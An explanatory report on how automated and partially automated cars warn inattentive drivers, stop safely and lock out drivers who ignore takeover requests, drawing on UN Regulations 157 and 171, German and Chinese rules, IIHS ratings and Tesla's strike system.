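In Germany, the equivalent duty has applied since sections 1a and 1b of the Road Traffic Act took effect on 21 June 2017, according to an earlier Bundestag research paper. As of May 2026, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the driver may turn away from the traffic while the automation is driving but must take over "unverzüglich" (without delay) when the system signals them to. They must also do so if they notice, or ought to notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

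The German duty has no fixed time limit. According to another Bundestag paper, "unverzüglich" means without culpable hesitation, which has to be judged case by case. A driver who put the book down immediately but needed longer than expected to understand the traffic could therefore still meet the duty. However, drivers can't know in advance exactly how long they have.

After a crash, German civil law presumes that the driver was at fault unless they prove they took proper care. The car must store its position and the time of any takeover request, which helps a court distinguish a late response from a malfunction. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable even without fault, and victims can claim directly from the compulsory insurer. This protects victims well but weakens the driver's incentive to respond to takeover requests, since a driver who ignored one may personally pay much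 less than the damage costs.

A recent reform leaves these duties unchanged. In section 1b, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2026) only replaces "highly or fully automated" with "automated". The Bundestag passed the bill on 26 March 2026 without further changes to that section, and the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, approved it on 8 May.

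In the readiness calculation, liability is a very large penalty with a very small chance of being imposed. Judging by the speed-camera results, such a penalty may deter poorly. The stronger case for liability is that, unlike a chime or a lockout, it lets a court examine who was at fault and provides compensation when someone has been hurt.

### Measures without a penalty

A designer may be able to keep people ready without making the consequences of neglect worse. Real requests are rare, so the designer can add practice ones. In a laboratory study published in *Nature*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

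Airports use a related method called threat image projection. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and the screener learns straight afterwards that the threat was artificial. Screeners see more targets and get feedback even if missing one carries no penalty. A car could prompt the driver to put a hand on the wheel without handing over control. That would give the driver practice in noticing and responding, but not in the harder skill of working out what the traffic is doing.

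Rewards don't discourage people from using the automation, because a driver who dislikes the scheme can ignore it without losing anything. But they can be expensive. In the earlier example of a car that makes one request every 50 hours, the reward for each answered request would have to be equivalent to about 195 minutes to make staying ready worthwhile. A ready driver would earn the equivalent of 3.7 minutes per hour on average, although they give up the equivalent of only two by staying ready. The reward has to be that large because an unready driver would still answer 45% of requests and be rewarded for them.

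The effect may also stop when the payments do. Mazureck and van Hattem (2006) described a Dutch trial in which drivers earned rewards for keeping to the speed limit and a safe distance from the car ahead. Their driving improved while the rewards lasted, but much of the improvement disappeared afterwards. Those drivers could earn rewards continuously, whereas a bonus for answering takeover requests that come once every 50 hours would encourage drivers far less often.

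Shorter watches make it less tiring to stay ready. In an experiment in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. Those who watched for two hours missed more jumps after the first half hour, but those who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests kept up their performance. On *Danio*, the master and the chief officer shared the watchkeeping, six hours on and six hours off. Unlike an alarm, a third officer would have let them sleep more, at the cost of another salary.

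Google plans outages of Chubby, a lock service that lets programs on many machines agree on which of them may use a shared resource. According to Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), the global version failed so rarely that other teams built services that could not run without it. Its rare failures then caused outages that the public noticed. Google's engineers therefore set a target for Chubby's availability. If real failures haven't brought availability down to the target in a given quarter, the engineers take Chubby offline, so teams discover unsafe dependencies soon after creating them.

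The outage mainly hurts teams without a working alternative, because their services fail, so nobody has to judge which teams were careless. It may also affect the public if services they use go down, but the engineers can choose when it happens and end it quickly. A carmaker has less freedom, because switching off the automation without warning on a motorway would create the danger that the switch-off was meant to prevent. It could instead make the automation unavailable for an entire trip now and then, starting before the driver sets off. This would give the driver practice at driving, though not at responding to requests to take over.

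### Matching the cost to the situation

Different causes of neglect call for different costs, and a designer can combine them. A car might first sound a chime, then let the driver restart the function only after stopping the car, and withdraw it from drivers who repeatedly ignore the chime. The table gives a starting point for each situation.

| Situation | Suitable cost or measure | Why |
|---|---|---|
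| The supervisor often looks away out of habit | Annoyance | It follows each lapse within seconds, and a mistake does little harm |
| An alert supervisor ignores a request because the fallback is safe | A short delay after the stop is complete | It removes the convenience of ignoring the request without delaying other traffic further |
| The same supervisor keeps ignoring requests | Loss of the function, with a way to correct errors | It grows with how much the supervisor relies on the automation |
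| Somebody else can take over in time | Exposure, using an alarm the supervisor cannot turn off | It brings help even if the supervisor is asleep or ill |
| An ignored request has injured someone | Legal liability | A court can examine the evidence and award compensation |
| Real requests are very rare | Practice requests | They keep the response familiar without a real emergency |
| The supervisor is tired | Shorter watches or a rest | A penalty cannot restore alertness |
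| Other teams assume that a service will never fail | Planned outages | They reveal who has no alternative, at a time the operator chooses |

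## Timing the warnings and keeping the stop safe

A car normally warns its driver several times before it stops. The designer has to choose how long to wait at each stage and how to stop the car without endangering the people behind it. Regulation No. 157 (for conditional automation) and Regulation No. 171 (for partial automation) give figures for much of this.

### Conditional automation: at least ten seconds

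Under United Nations Regulation No. 157, a driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond to a transition demand before the car begins to stop.

The demand starts with a visual signal combined with a sound, a vibration or both. If the driver is watching a film on the car's own display, the car must switch it off at the same moment. This removes one reason for ignoring the demand, but a driver who is reading a book can keep reading.

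Within four seconds, the car must escalate the warning and, if it is moving, add a signal the driver can feel. The stronger warning continues until the driver takes over or the minimum risk manoeuvre begins. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving and may slow down, but it generally must not stop unless something is in its way.

After ten seconds without a response, the car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre. The regulation sets no fixed upper limit, so a manufacturer can allow longer. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or braking, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

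Taking hold of the wheel ends the demand only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road ahead or the mirrors. The locomotive alerter has no such check, so an engineer could reset it while half asleep. The driver can also take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel.

A car that cannot drive itself beyond a certain motorway exit must send the demand early enough to stop before the exit even if nobody responds within the ten seconds. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at a deceleration of 4 m/s². It must therefore send the demand at least 524 metres before the exit, unless it slows down while waiting.

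Each extra second of waiting adds 36 metres. Allowing 18 seconds, which one critic says some drivers need, would require about 813 metres. It is easy to warn drivers that far ahead of a mapped exit, but much harder for a load that has just fallen off a lorry. The car must demand that the driver take over as soon as it detects an unexpected problem, and handle the situation itself until the driver does.

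The car must also check between demands that the driver could respond. It must give a distinctive warning if it has detected fewer than two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, in the last 30 seconds. If that warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand. In a car that complies with the regulation, a driver could therefore be asleep for 45 seconds before the demand and at least 55 seconds before the stop begins. The system is doing all the driving and nobody has to watch it, so this delay is less alarming than it would be in a partially automated car.

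### Partial automation: at most 18 seconds

United Nations Regulation No 171 sets deadlines for the car instead of a minimum waiting time for the driver, who should have been watching the road all along. Suppose that a driver travelling faster than 10 km/h looks down at a phone at time zero and doesn't look up again. The car must meet these deadlines:

- **5 seconds:** The car gives an eyes-on request, which is a visual message normally accompanied by a sound or vibration.
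- **8 seconds:** It makes the request more intense, and must now use a sound, a vibration or both.
- **13 seconds:** It gives a direct control alert, which tells the driver to take over the steering, or both steering and speed, without assistance.
- **18 seconds:** It begins the driver unavailability response.

The car must begin to stop within ten seconds of the first escalated warning, not of the direct control alert, so the latest permitted start is 5 + 3 + 10 = 18 seconds after the driver looks down. At 130 km/h, the car would travel 650 metres in that time. The manufacturer may skip stages or start with a stronger warning, so a car can begin to stop much sooner. The manufacturer may also delay a warning while another is active, and the calculation assumes that none was active when the driver looked down.

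The instrument panel does not count as somewhere the driver needs to look. A look back at the road can count as paying attention again if it lasts long enough for the situation, and at least 200 milliseconds. A driver might therefore try to reset the timer with a quick glance every four seconds. The regulation requires manufacturers to respond to repeated short lapses, for instance by requiring a longer look or giving the next eyes-on request immediately.

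Hands-on warnings follow a separate sequence. If the driver lets go of the wheel, the car must issue a hands-on request within five seconds, or within ten as long as it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. It must escalate the request within another ten seconds and begin to stop within ten seconds of that. A driver who watches the road with no hands on the wheel could therefore have up to 30 seconds before the car begins to stop, but one who looks away and lets go at the same time has at most 18, because the eyes-on sequence is faster.

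### How the IIHS times compare

The IIHS also sets time limits, but it uses them to rate cars rather than approve them. To earn a "good" rating for attention reminders, a partially automated car must give two kinds of signal, such as a message and a chime, within ten seconds. Within 20 seconds, it must add a third kind or begin to slow down.

IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) describes how testers measure this. With the automation on, the driver looks down at the centre of the steering wheel, picks up a smartphone-sized foam block with the right hand and then holds it in both hands. A second person watches the road from the passenger seat. The trial lasts up to 35 seconds, and if the car begins to slow, the driver lets it lose 10 mph before ending the trial. The testers run three trials and use the worst result.

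The table compares the IIHS times with the latest times in Regulation No 171 for a driver who looks away and lets go of the wheel at the same time.

| Seconds | Regulation No 171 | IIHS "good" rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Eyes-on and hands-on requests | |
| 8 | Stronger eyes-on request | |
| 10 | | Two kinds of signal |
| 13 | Direct control alert | |
| 18 | Stop begins | |
| 20 | | Third kind of signal, or a slowdown |

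A car that took all the time Regulation No 171 allows would still meet the IIHS times if it began to slow within two seconds of starting its response. But a car could earn the IIHS rating for reminders by adding a vibration at 20 seconds without slowing down, even though Regulation No 171 would have required it to begin stopping by then.

The IIHS tests in daylight and good weather, with a driver who wears no sunglasses. A good result therefore shows how quickly a car responds when its camera has a clear view, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly the car would respond to a tired driver at night.

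### Amendments to Regulation No 171

The times above come from the original 2024 text, which governments have been amending quickly. The 01 series of amendments allows some systems to skip hands-on requests, according to *UN R171* (2024), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The committee that votes on these regulations adopted a 02 series in June 2026, according to the site's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*.

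GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises the proposal behind the 02 series. The proposal covers manoeuvres that the car starts itself, both off the motorway and while it is not asking the driver to hold the wheel. It also strengthens the monitoring of disengaged drivers and the strategies for warning them. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a late change added a cut-off of 1 September 2029 for accepting type approvals, presumably those granted under earlier versions.

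When a UN working party discussed the draft in January 2026, Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but warned that the extra freedom could bring partial automation too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the task force that drafted the changes replied that each new series adds uses and is not meant to correct safety deficiencies. That explains why the amendments come so often, but it doesn't answer China's question.

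Governments are due to vote on further changes in November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. One proposal would clarify how a car under the original text assesses whether the driver is looking away. Another, for the 01 series, would let a car stop asking for hands on the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary. Such a car would have to rely more on its driver-facing camera, so sunglasses and poor light would become a bigger problem.

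### Choosing between early and late warnings

An earlier warning catches a lapse sooner, but it also interrupts drivers who were about to look up anyway. As a made-up example, suppose a careful driver looks away for more than three seconds six times an hour, and for more than five seconds once an hour. Moving the first warning from five seconds to three would raise unnecessary warnings from one an hour to six. In a real lapse at 130 km/h, the car would travel 72 metres less before the warning.

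False alarms can teach drivers to dismiss the chime, but if the manufacturer delays the chime to avoid them, a car whose driver has fallen asleep goes unsupervised for longer. During that time, the car still steers and can brake for an obstacle, but nobody is ready to correct its mistakes.

Escalating the warnings eases this trade-off. After five seconds, the driver may only be taking a long look at something, so the car should use a warning that does little harm if it is wrong. A driver who has also ignored a stronger warning and an order to take control is much more likely to be asleep, ill or unwilling to respond. That evidence is strong enough to justify a stop, even though mistakenly stopping an attentive driver would do far more harm than an unnecessary chime.

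A second sensor can also help, as with the delayed hands-on request. A driver with no hands on the wheel might be about to fall asleep or might just be resting their arms. If a camera shows that their eyes are on the road, the harmless explanation is more likely, so the car can wait a few seconds longer before interrupting.

In conditional automation, the main danger of acting too early is that the car will stop for drivers who are already responding. A driver who was allowed to read needs time to put the book down and understand the traffic, so a car that began to stop after three seconds would often make this mistake. But a car that waited 30 seconds at 130 km/h would need to detect problems more than a kilometre ahead, or handle them without the driver's help.

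### Brief braking as a warning

A brief touch of the brakes can alert drivers who miss other warnings. A driver can look away from a message and may not hear a chime through headphones, but will probably feel the car jerk. Regulation No. 157 allows the car to brake briefly harder than usual during the minimum risk manoeuvre to get the driver's attention.

The jolt doesn't have to change the car's speed much. Braking at 5 m/s² for 0.4 seconds slows the car by 2 m/s, or about 7 km/h. At very low speeds, this could stop the car, and the regulation makes an exception for a car that stops because of such a warning when travelling below 20 km/h.

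Unlike a chime, braking affects people outside the car. The driver behind may brake too, and in dense traffic the slowdown can spread backwards. Braking therefore makes more sense after quieter warnings have failed. It may also startle the driver into pulling at the wheel, so the car should not treat every sudden movement as a decision to take over. Regulation No. 157 requires a threshold of force and duration for steering inputs, and the threshold must depend partly on whether the driver is attentive.

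### How the car should stop

During a minimum risk manoeuvre, a conditionally automated car must aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². This is firm braking, but the regulation treats braking as an emergency manoeuvre only above 5 m/s². At 4 m/s², a car travelling at 130 km/h takes about nine seconds to stop. The car may brake harder than this after a severe failure, or very briefly as a warning.

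The hazard lights come on when the manoeuvre begins. They switch off during a lane change so that the car can use its indicators, then come back on. Once the car has stopped, they stay on until someone turns them off.

The least risky place to stop might be an emergency lane, the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the car's own lane, depending on the circumstances. A system that can drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. A system limited to 60 km/h may lack that ability and stop in its own lane, which is less dangerous in a traffic jam than on an open motorway.

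Changing lanes has risks too, so the car may do it only if doing so minimises the risk to its occupants and other road users. It should first slow down if that would help, and normally has to wait at least three seconds after starting the manoeuvre. If the hard shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop partly across the lane marking.

The rules allow a car to disrupt other drivers slightly more in a minimum risk manoeuvre than in an ordinary lane change. In an ordinary lane change, the car must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.0 m/s², whereas in a minimum risk manoeuvre it must aim to keep that braking to no more than 3.7 m/s². If it is moving to the hard shoulder or a slower lane, it may also leave a gap of half a second instead of one second. The extra disruption is reasonable if it gets a stopped car out of the traffic.

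For partial automation, Regulation No 171 relies on Regulation No 79 for the technical details of the stop. If the system already offers lane changes that the driver confirms or the car starts by itself, the car must also be able to change lanes during a stop on a motorway. It must then move to a slower or emergency lane where that is possible and safe. A system without these lane changes may stop in its current lane.

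The start of the stop also needs a precise definition, because without one, testers cannot tell whether the warnings and hazard lights came on at the right time. According to GlobalAutoRegs, France presented a proposal in January 2026 to measure their timing more accurately against the moment the stop begins.

### Why the stop must not be the penalty

A harsher stop would penalise the driver by endangering the people behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 130 km/h, and the driver of the second takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the first car brakes at 4 m/s², the second driver needs a gap of about 14 metres to avoid a collision. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the second driver needs about 81 metres. A two-second gap, which is 72 metres at this speed, would be ample for the gentler stop but too short for the harsher one.

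Stopping in a live lane when the hard shoulder was available would have the same fault. In the readiness calculation, a penalty is supposed to raise K, the driver's own loss from an unanswered request, without raising S, the total loss to everybody. A harsher or more exposed stop raises both. Much of the extra loss falls on people who ignored no warning and cannot make the driver more attentive.

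The penalty would also be very uneven. Most drivers would get a fright and might soon forget it, while a few would die because a lorry happened to be close behind. Restricting the automation after the stop avoids these problems.

### Deaths in stopped Teslas

At about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October 2025, a Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry driver tried to avoid the car but clipped its rear and pushed it into the side of a second lorry. The Tesla's driver died at the scene. The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped.

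Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the crash to a report Tesla filed with the federal road safety regulator. The report lists the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph. Tesla redacted the description of the crash and the software version, so the public can't tell whether the car was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

Another driver died in similar circumstances. Gizmodo's *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died* and TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* cite Electrek's finding that driver assistance was active in that crash too.

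**An unanswered warning is not known to have caused either stop.** Electrek suggests that the car in the Florida crash may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, a fault Tesla drivers have often reported. It also mentions that the driver may have had a medical emergency while the system held the car in place. A driver unavailability response would also fit the public facts, but so would several other explanations. It would be wrong to use these deaths as evidence that safe stops kill drivers who ignore warnings.

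OECD's *Intoxicated Driver Relies on Tesla Autopilot, Car Stops on Florida Highway* (2026) reports another Florida case, in which a heavily intoxicated woman turned on Autopilot to get home and fell asleep. The car detected that she was unresponsive and eventually stopped on the highway. The account is an AI-generated summary, so it is weaker evidence than a police report. If it is accurate, the system prevented her from travelling further while asleep but left her in a stationary car on a highway.

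The fatal stops show how dangerous a stationary car in a live lane can be, whatever caused them. They strengthen the case for requiring partially automated cars to reach the hard shoulder whenever they safely can, including cars whose systems do not otherwise change lanes.

They also show why investigators need to know what happened before a car stopped. A record of each warning, the driver's response and the reason for braking would help them distinguish a driver unavailability response from braking for an imaginary obstacle. Tesla's report indicates that the company holds data from the car, and Electrek argues that it should release that data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the 02 series of amendments to Regulation No 171 requires safety-critical occurrences to be reported to approval authorities. Outside researchers can learn from those reports only if the authorities publish the reason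 for the stop.

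## Locking people out after ignored requests

A penalty that begins after the car has stopped can't make the stop itself more dangerous. The obvious choice is a lockout, a period when the driver can't use the automation. A short lockout ends when the driver restarts the car. A longer one may follow several strikes, which are recorded lapses that the manufacturer counts across trips.

### Conditional automation: a restart after every stop

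Paragraphs 5.5.4 and 5.5.5 of United Nations Regulation No. 157 impose a short lockout after any minimum risk manoeuvre. It lasts until a new engine start or run cycle, which normally means until the driver switches the car off and on again.

For a driver who has stopped on the hard shoulder, that might take less than a minute. The driver then has to rejoin the traffic manually and turn the system on again, since it must be off by default after a restart. It will turn on only if the driver is belted and available and the system has passed a self-check. These steps are a small burden compared with the stop.

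Having to restart the car can inconvenience a driver who responds late more than one who never responds. Under the regulation, the manoeuvre ends when the car stops or when the driver deactivates the system. Read literally, this means a driver who takes the wheel two seconds after the car begins to slow is locked out while still moving at motorway speed. They have to find somewhere to park before they can restart the car, which might take five minutes. A driver who ignored the demand is already stationary and can restart at once.

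If restarting the car clears the lockout, a driver who ignored the requests until the car stopped can clear it immediately, while a driver who took over late must stop first. This rewards the wrong driver, because a late takeover is much better for the traffic behind than no takeover. It also gives the stopped driver a reason to stay longer on the hard shoulder. A lockout that lasted for the next 30 minutes of driving would treat both drivers alike and remove the reason to restart in a dangerous place.

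### Partial automation: a lockout after the second response

The lockout in United Nations Regulation No 171 begins later. Under paragraph 5.5.4.2.8.1, manufacturers must have a strategy to disable the system for the rest of the run cycle when a driver shows "prolonged insufficient engagement". The strategy must cover at least the case where the driver's disengagement leads to more than one driver unavailability response.

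Suppose a driver reading messages on a phone ignores the car's warnings and takes control only after the car begins to slow. Under the minimum rule, the driver can turn the automation back on. The lockout becomes compulsory only if the car begins a second response during the same run cycle. The rule counts responses when they begin, so the driver can't avoid the lockout by taking control each time before the car stops.

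A driver who always looks up at the last warning never triggers a response, and so could neglect the road many times on one journey without reaching the compulsory lockout. A manufacturer may lock drivers out sooner, because two responses is only the point at which it must.

The restart also limits the penalty a lockout can impose. In the earlier invented example, the automation was worth six minutes per hour to the driver, so losing it for the last two hours of a trip would be as bad as losing 12 minutes. But a driver who can leave the motorway and restart the car in five minutes will never lose more than five. If they were going to stop for fuel anyway, they lose almost nothing beyond the wait.

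The paragraph does not require the car to keep a record of the first response through a restart. If the manufacturer resets the count with each run cycle, a driver who causes only one response per trip never faces the compulsory lockout.

### Whether the rules are meant to deter drivers

Neither regulation says that its lockout is meant to deter drivers. Their wording and structure suggest different purposes.

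The restart rule in Regulation No. 157 makes more sense as a precaution after something has gone wrong than as a penalty for neglect. It appears in the section on system safety and fail-safe responses, whereas the introduction mentions misuse by drivers when describing a separate section, on the human-machine interface. The restart is also compulsory after "any" minimum risk manoeuvre, including one that the car performs because its brakes have failed or a tyre has suddenly lost pressure, so a driver who did nothing wrong would have to restart the car just like one who ignored the demand. The rule that the stopped car must not move off without manual input has an even clearer safety purpose, because otherwise the car might drive away with an unconscious driver.

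Regulation No 171 places its lockout under a heading about repeated or prolonged driver disengagement and makes it depend on the driver's conduct. The regulation's introduction says that the systems covered should aim to prevent foreseeable misuse and abuse. That aim is closer to deterrence, but a lockout can also prevent misuse by taking the system away from a driver who misuses it. The introduction also says that the regulation sets no requirements for drivers.

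The negotiators evidently disagreed about the lockout. GlobalAutoRegs's list of drafting papers includes a July 2024 proposal by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, on repeated or prolonged disengagement. In September, Japan and the United Kingdom submitted what they called a compromise proposal for a "lockout provision". The titles show that the length or trigger of the lockout was under negotiation, but not what each side thought the lockout would achieve.

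### What counts as restarting the car

The phrase "engine start/run cycle" was written to cover more than one kind of car, but it is still hard to apply. An electric car has no engine to start. A petrol car with a stop-start system may restart its engine at every red light without the driver doing anything. Under both regulations, an automatic restart need not turn the automation off. Paragraph 5.5.5 of Regulation No. 157 has no matching exception, so someone could argue that an automatic restart also ends the lockout.

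In 2024, the United Kingdom proposed clearer wording for the conditions under which the system becomes available again. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* (2024) records that the working party agreed to consider "technology neutral wording" for these conditions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a matching British proposal for Regulation No 171 sought to clarify when the system could be reinstated automatically. A September 2024 GlobalAutoRegs entry describes a further paper that aligned the regulations' use of "activation" for the powertrain.

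Regulation No. 157 was then changed twice. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) lists one change to the original regulation, and GlobalAutoRegs lists another to the 01 series, which allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. Both were proposed in April 2025 and later adopted. The summaries describe changes of terminology, and the reason given for the British proposal was technological neutrality. The summaries show no attempt to make the lockout a stronger deterrent.

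### New rules in the United Nations and China

The 01 series of amendments to Regulation No 171 allows some cars to skip hands-on requests. It has bound the countries applying the regulation since 26 September 2025 (United Nations notification, 2025). The proposed 02 series, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would improve driver monitoring. That could produce more lockouts, even if their length stays the same, because cars would detect more lapses.

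Hands-free driving also makes it more important to impose lockouts at the right time. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* warns that hands-free driving will make drivers less attentive. If ETSC is right, the same lockout will have to deter more neglect, and the system will have fewer signals from the driver's hands to judge when to impose it.

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, covering buses and lorries as well as cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls it the first global regulation of its kind. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will be Regulation No. 185. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expects it to enter into force in January 2027. It has its own fallback requirements, so a manufacturer shouldn't assume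 that the restart rule in Regulation No. 157 also applies to a vehicle approved under No. 185.

China has issued separate mandatory standards for automated driving and driver assistance. The automated driving standard, GB 44721, has a restart rule much like the one in Regulation No. 157. If the person responsible for taking over a Level 3 car fails to do so, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, and the system can be reactivated only after a new start of the powertrain, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

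| Rule | What triggers the lockout | What ends it | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157, 01 series | Any minimum risk manoeuvre | A new run cycle | In force since 4 January 2023 |
| UN Regulation No 171, original version | At the latest, a second driver unavailability response caused by disengagement | The end of the run cycle | In force since 22 September 2024 |
| China's GB 44721, Level 3 | A minimum risk manoeuvre | A new start of the powertrain | New types from 1 July 2027, all types from 1 July 2028 |

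China's standard for combined driver assistance, its term for partial automation, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*). It sets different requirements for systems that keep to one lane, those that handle several lanes and those that follow a navigation route, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. The restart rule in the table belongs to the automated driving standard and does not apply to these systems.

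### Tesla's strikes and other manufacturers' lockouts

Tesla used short lockouts before it introduced strikes. From 2016, a driver who repeatedly ignored Autopilot's audible warnings within an hour had to park before Autosteer, its steering function, would work again.

In late 2021, Tesla added a longer penalty for customers testing its Full Self-Driving Beta software. If a driver ignored several warnings and the car switched the automation off for the rest of the trip, Tesla counted a strike. Drivers with too many strikes lost access to the beta. Switching the automation off voluntarily did not count as a strike. Any strike system needs this exemption, because a driver should never hesitate to take control for fear of a penalty.

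Tesla extended suspensions to Autosteer in December 2023, in a recall of about two million cars in the United States. The recall notice was more explicit about the purpose than the United Nations texts are, saying that Autosteer's existing controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. After the recall, Tesla suspended drivers for about a week if they got five strikes in a car with a cabin camera, or three in a car without one. In 2024, it began to remove one strike for each week without a new one.

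General Motors' Super Cruise allows hands-free driving on mapped roads. A driver who is locked out after ignoring its warnings has to switch the vehicle off and on again to use Super Cruise again. Ford's BlueCruise, a similar system, slows the car if the driver doesn't respond. Slowing down is part of the fallback, not a lockout, although drivers may well dislike it as much.

In its rating for emergency procedures, the IIHS also expects a car to lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive after they ignore escalating warnings. The rating covers slowing the car and calling for help too, so a mark of "acceptable", such as Autopilot received, doesn't by itself show whether a car has the lockout.

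A lockout for the rest of the drive follows quickly and is easy to understand, but the driver starts the next trip with a clean record. Strikes that carry over between trips can identify a driver who neglects the road on every trip, but the penalty comes some time after most of the lapses, and the record may contain mistakes.

### How quickly strikes should clear

Strikes have to expire, or everybody who drives for long enough will lose the function. The time a strike takes to expire can matter more than the number of strikes allowed.

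Suppose a driver gets a strike every four days, starting on day 0, for ignoring the car's requests. The manufacturer suspends the function at the fifth strike. If one strike clears after every seven days without a new one, none clears in time, and the driver loses the function on day 16. If a strike clears after 3.5 days without a new one, each clears half a day before the next arrives. The driver then never has more than one strike and keeps the function, despite ignoring requests about 90 times a year.

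Real lapses are less regular, so suppose that strikes arrive at random, still once every four days on average. Some gaps are long enough to clear a strike even under the seven-day rule, and some are too short to clear one even under the 3.5-day rule. The table shows the average time from the first strike to the suspension. Its last column instead describes an attentive driver who receives only false strikes, at random and about once every 30 days.

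| One strike clears after | Regular strikes, one every 4 days | Random strikes, one every 4 days on average | Random false strikes, one every 30 days on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 16 days | 16 days | 120 days |
| 7 clean days | 16 days | about 20 days | about 31 years |
| 3.5 clean days | No suspension | about 38 days | more than 400 years |

If strikes were never forgiven, the attentive driver would lose the function after about four months. The seven-day rule already solves that problem. Halving the period to 3.5 days would barely help the attentive driver, but it would let the inattentive one keep the automation for nearly twice as long. A manufacturer would need another reason to halve it, such as evidence that false strikes happen much more often than once a month.

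A driver who can see the number of strikes can plan around it. With four strikes, they can comply for seven days until one clears, then ignore another request. Repeating this allows one deliberate lapse a week indefinitely, or two if strikes clear after 3.5 days.

If the manufacturer counts calendar days as "clean days", an owner's strikes can disappear while the car sits in a garage. Under the 3.5-day rule, somebody who drives only on Saturdays could earn a strike on every trip and never be suspended. Counting hours of attentive driving with the automation on, instead of days, would fix this.

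### Choosing the trigger, the threshold and the duration

Which drivers are penalized depends on the trigger. If only a completed stop triggers a lockout, a camera mistake is unlikely to cause one, because the driver has had several chances to correct it. But most inattentive drivers look up before the car stops, so they would avoid the penalty. A manufacturer that also counted ignored direct control alerts, the last warnings before the stop, would penalize many more of them. As the readiness calculation showed, it could then use a smaller penalty.

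The threshold is the number of lapses that lead to a lockout. A threshold above one protects drivers from occasional camera errors. If a camera wrongly records a lapse on one trip in 20, and these errors are independent, the chance of false lapses on two consecutive trips is 1 in 400. But the errors often aren't independent. A driver whose sunglasses cause an error today will probably wear them again tomorrow, and could collect five false lapses in five trips, in which case a higher threshold would only delay the lockout.

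The length of a suspension should depend on how much the driver uses the automation. In the invented example, a driver who uses it five hours a week loses 30 minutes from a week's suspension, while one who uses it for an hour a week loses only six. If a suspension takes five strikes, the first driver loses an average of six minutes per strike. That is far less than the 19 minutes needed to keep drivers ready in the conditionally automated car that makes one request every five hours, but more than the two minutes needed in a car that penalises an inattentive driver about once an hour.

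This comparison favours short lockouts for partial automation, as long as most serious lapses lead to one. A one-hour lockout after the first driver unavailability response would impose a penalty of up to six minutes, more than the two minutes the example requires, and the driver would notice it immediately. Strikes could then deal with the few drivers who cause responses on trip after trip. Strikes have a weakness that doesn't show up in averages, which is that the first four have no effect on the driver until the fifth arrives, so somebody who thinks little about the future may ignore them.

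A lockout should disable only convenience features. Emergency braking and lane-departure warnings should keep working because they protect other people and do little to encourage inattention. The lockout should begin only once the car has stopped or the driver has clearly taken control, so that the car doesn't withdraw steering assistance from a driver who isn't yet holding the wheel.

### Whether the penalty follows the driver or the car

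Applying the lockout to the car is simplest, because the manufacturer doesn't have to know who was driving. This works well for a lockout that lasts one trip, since the same person usually drives the whole way. If two people share the driving, however, one may lose access to the automation because the other ignored its requests.

A week-long suspension makes the problem worse. Tesla's early strike rules counted lapses by anyone who drove the car, so one careless family member could use up the whole household's limit, then escape the penalty by borrowing another car. Similarly, a customer could return a hire car with four strikes on it, leaving the next customer one strike away from a suspension.

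If strikes count against the driver, the car has to identify who is driving. A driver profile or a personal key is convenient, but people lend keys and forget to change profiles. Facial recognition is harder to avoid, but it requires the manufacturer to process more sensitive data. Even then, the strikes normally apply only in that manufacturer's cars. Applying them in other cars would require a shared database, which seems excessive for a penalty meant to make people look up from their phones.

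A reasonable compromise is to lock out the car's automation for the current trip and suspend a driver for longer only when the car has confidently identified them. If the car can't identify the driver, the short lockout still applies, but nobody gets a strike for someone else's behavior.

### Correcting a mistake

A lockout lasting one trip would be over before anyone could review it, so drivers need protection before it begins. The car can skip the penalty if something covered the camera, the sensors disagreed or a warning chime failed. It should still stop, because the driver may be unconscious, but a safe stop doesn't have to count as a strike.

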